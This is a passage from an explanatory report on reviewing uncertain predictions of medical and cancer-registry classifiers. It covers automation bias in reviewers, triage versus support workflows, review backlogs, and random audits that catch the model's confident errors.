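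The bias matters more in a referral queue than in ordinary use, because the model is wrong more often on the cases in the queue. If 44% of the predictions shown to reviewers are wrong, as estimated for the dementia transcripts, readers who behaved like the inexperienced radiologists would be right in about 53% of cases (0.56 × 79.7% + 0.44 × 19.8%), and those who behaved like the very experienced ones in about 66%. Showing them the prediction would help only if they were less accurate without it. The figures come from a simulated system and a different task, so the calculation can only suggest the size of the problem.

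A randomised study of 457 clinicians, summarised in *From model failure to system harm* (2026), also found that advice from a systematically biased model lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing the model's reasons on the image did not significantly reduce this harm. In a simulation with 223 health professionals, correct advice made a correct decision about ten times as likely, and wrong advice lowered accuracy below their unaided level. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), which cites the simulation, adds that people defer more when an answer is hard to verify. The answers for most referred reports are hard to verify.

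Most of this evidence comes from images or complete cases, but *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a 2026 simulation in which 20 radiology residents judged written descriptions of breast findings. The more advanced residents had about a tenth the odds of automation bias of the others, but the sample was very small and the result needs confirmation.

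Popat and Ive distinguish two ways of using referral. In triage, the reviewer decides the referred cases without seeing the model's answer. In support, the clinician decides every case and uses the model as a check, paying more attention where the two disagree. Triage saves more time and avoids automation bias on the referred cases, but support ensures that a person still reviews the cases the model classifies with high confidence.

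A compromise for edema reports would be to record the reviewer's own reading before showing the model's probability. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (2026) recommends an independent first assessment of this kind, checks for contradicting evidence, and training cases in which the AI is deliberately wrong. If reviewers change their answers after seeing the probability, the hospital has a record of the changes and can later check whether they were improvements.

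The registries, by contrast, show registrars the model's predictions for the reports it couldn't code. A shortlist probably saves registrars a lot of typing and searching when there are 626 cell types to choose from, but it wouldn't for a yes-or-no question about edema.

Clinicians who review uncertain cases need the knowledge to judge them, time to think about them, and the authority to overrule the system, according to work cited in *From model failure to system harm*. When a report is hedged, they also need access to the X-ray or the patient as well as the text.

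Delays grow quickly if a hospital sets its cut-off without considering staffing. If reviewers can read 100 reports a day and 120 arrive, the backlog grows by 20 a day, and after two weeks a new report waits nearly three days. That wait doesn't matter for a cancer registry but could be fatal for a patient with edema. The system therefore needs a default for overdue reports. With the costs used here, it should act on any report above the 10% threshold while the review is pending.

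### Errors that never reach a reviewer

A referral score based on the model's own probabilities can't flag the model's confident mistakes. The invented classifier gives 800 reports a 1% probability of edema, and 24 of those patients have it. At a referral rate of 20%, reviewers see every other report and none of these 24. At 60%, they find only about half of them. A cost-based score does no better, because it uses the same 1% probability. Reviewers miss errors learned from a labelling rule, such as CheXpert's misreading of the denied fracture, for the same reason.

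Retraining on the reviewers' answers doesn't solve the problem of confident mistakes. Ding and colleagues recommend sending uncertain or especially informative records to registrars and using their labels to improve the model. This uses labelling time efficiently, but the new labels come almost entirely from the doubtful range. The confident mistakes keep their old labels, even though the model may look better after several rounds on every case that reviewers have checked.

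The remedy is for someone to read a random sample of the reports that the system did not refer. This works best when the hospital mixes these reports, unmarked, into the ordinary queue, so that reviewers give them the same attention as the rest. The missed cases that reviewers find can offset most of the cost. With a miss rate of 3%, reading one of the invented classifier's 800 confident negatives costs 0.3 and saves 0.27 on average, and the hospital can also use the results to repair the model.

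Hands and colleagues audited 600 reports, including 243 that the Seattle model had rejected and no person had ever checked. The specialists found nothing reportable in those 243. An audit of this size that finds no cases is still consistent with a true miss rate of up to 1.2%, or about 2,500 of the roughly 209,000 such reports in the test set. The only missed case the audit found was a new diagnosis of leukaemia in a report that a staff member, not the model, had put under "No cancer".

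They also examined 30 of the 478 reports that the Kentucky model rejected although the registry had labelled them reportable. They found nothing reportable in 26 of these, so those labels were probably wrong. The other four were real misses, all in unusual cases such as a rare head and neck cancer. The model's miss rate was highest for cancers of the tongue, mouth and gum, and close to zero for breast and lung cancer.

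Random audits are slow to catch errors in rare cases. Reviewers can need to read about 3,000 reports to find a fault that affects one in 1,000, which takes nearly three years at 90 reports a month. A hospital can shorten this by reserving part of the audit for rare diagnoses and unusual wording, and by sending a reviewer any report to which an unrelated program, such as a language model, assigns a different label than the classifier does.

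An audit also requires the hospital to keep the reports that its system sets aside. Until November 2023, a third-party filter screened Kentucky's pathology reports before they reached the registry. It never delivered the ones it rejected, so the registry could not check them.
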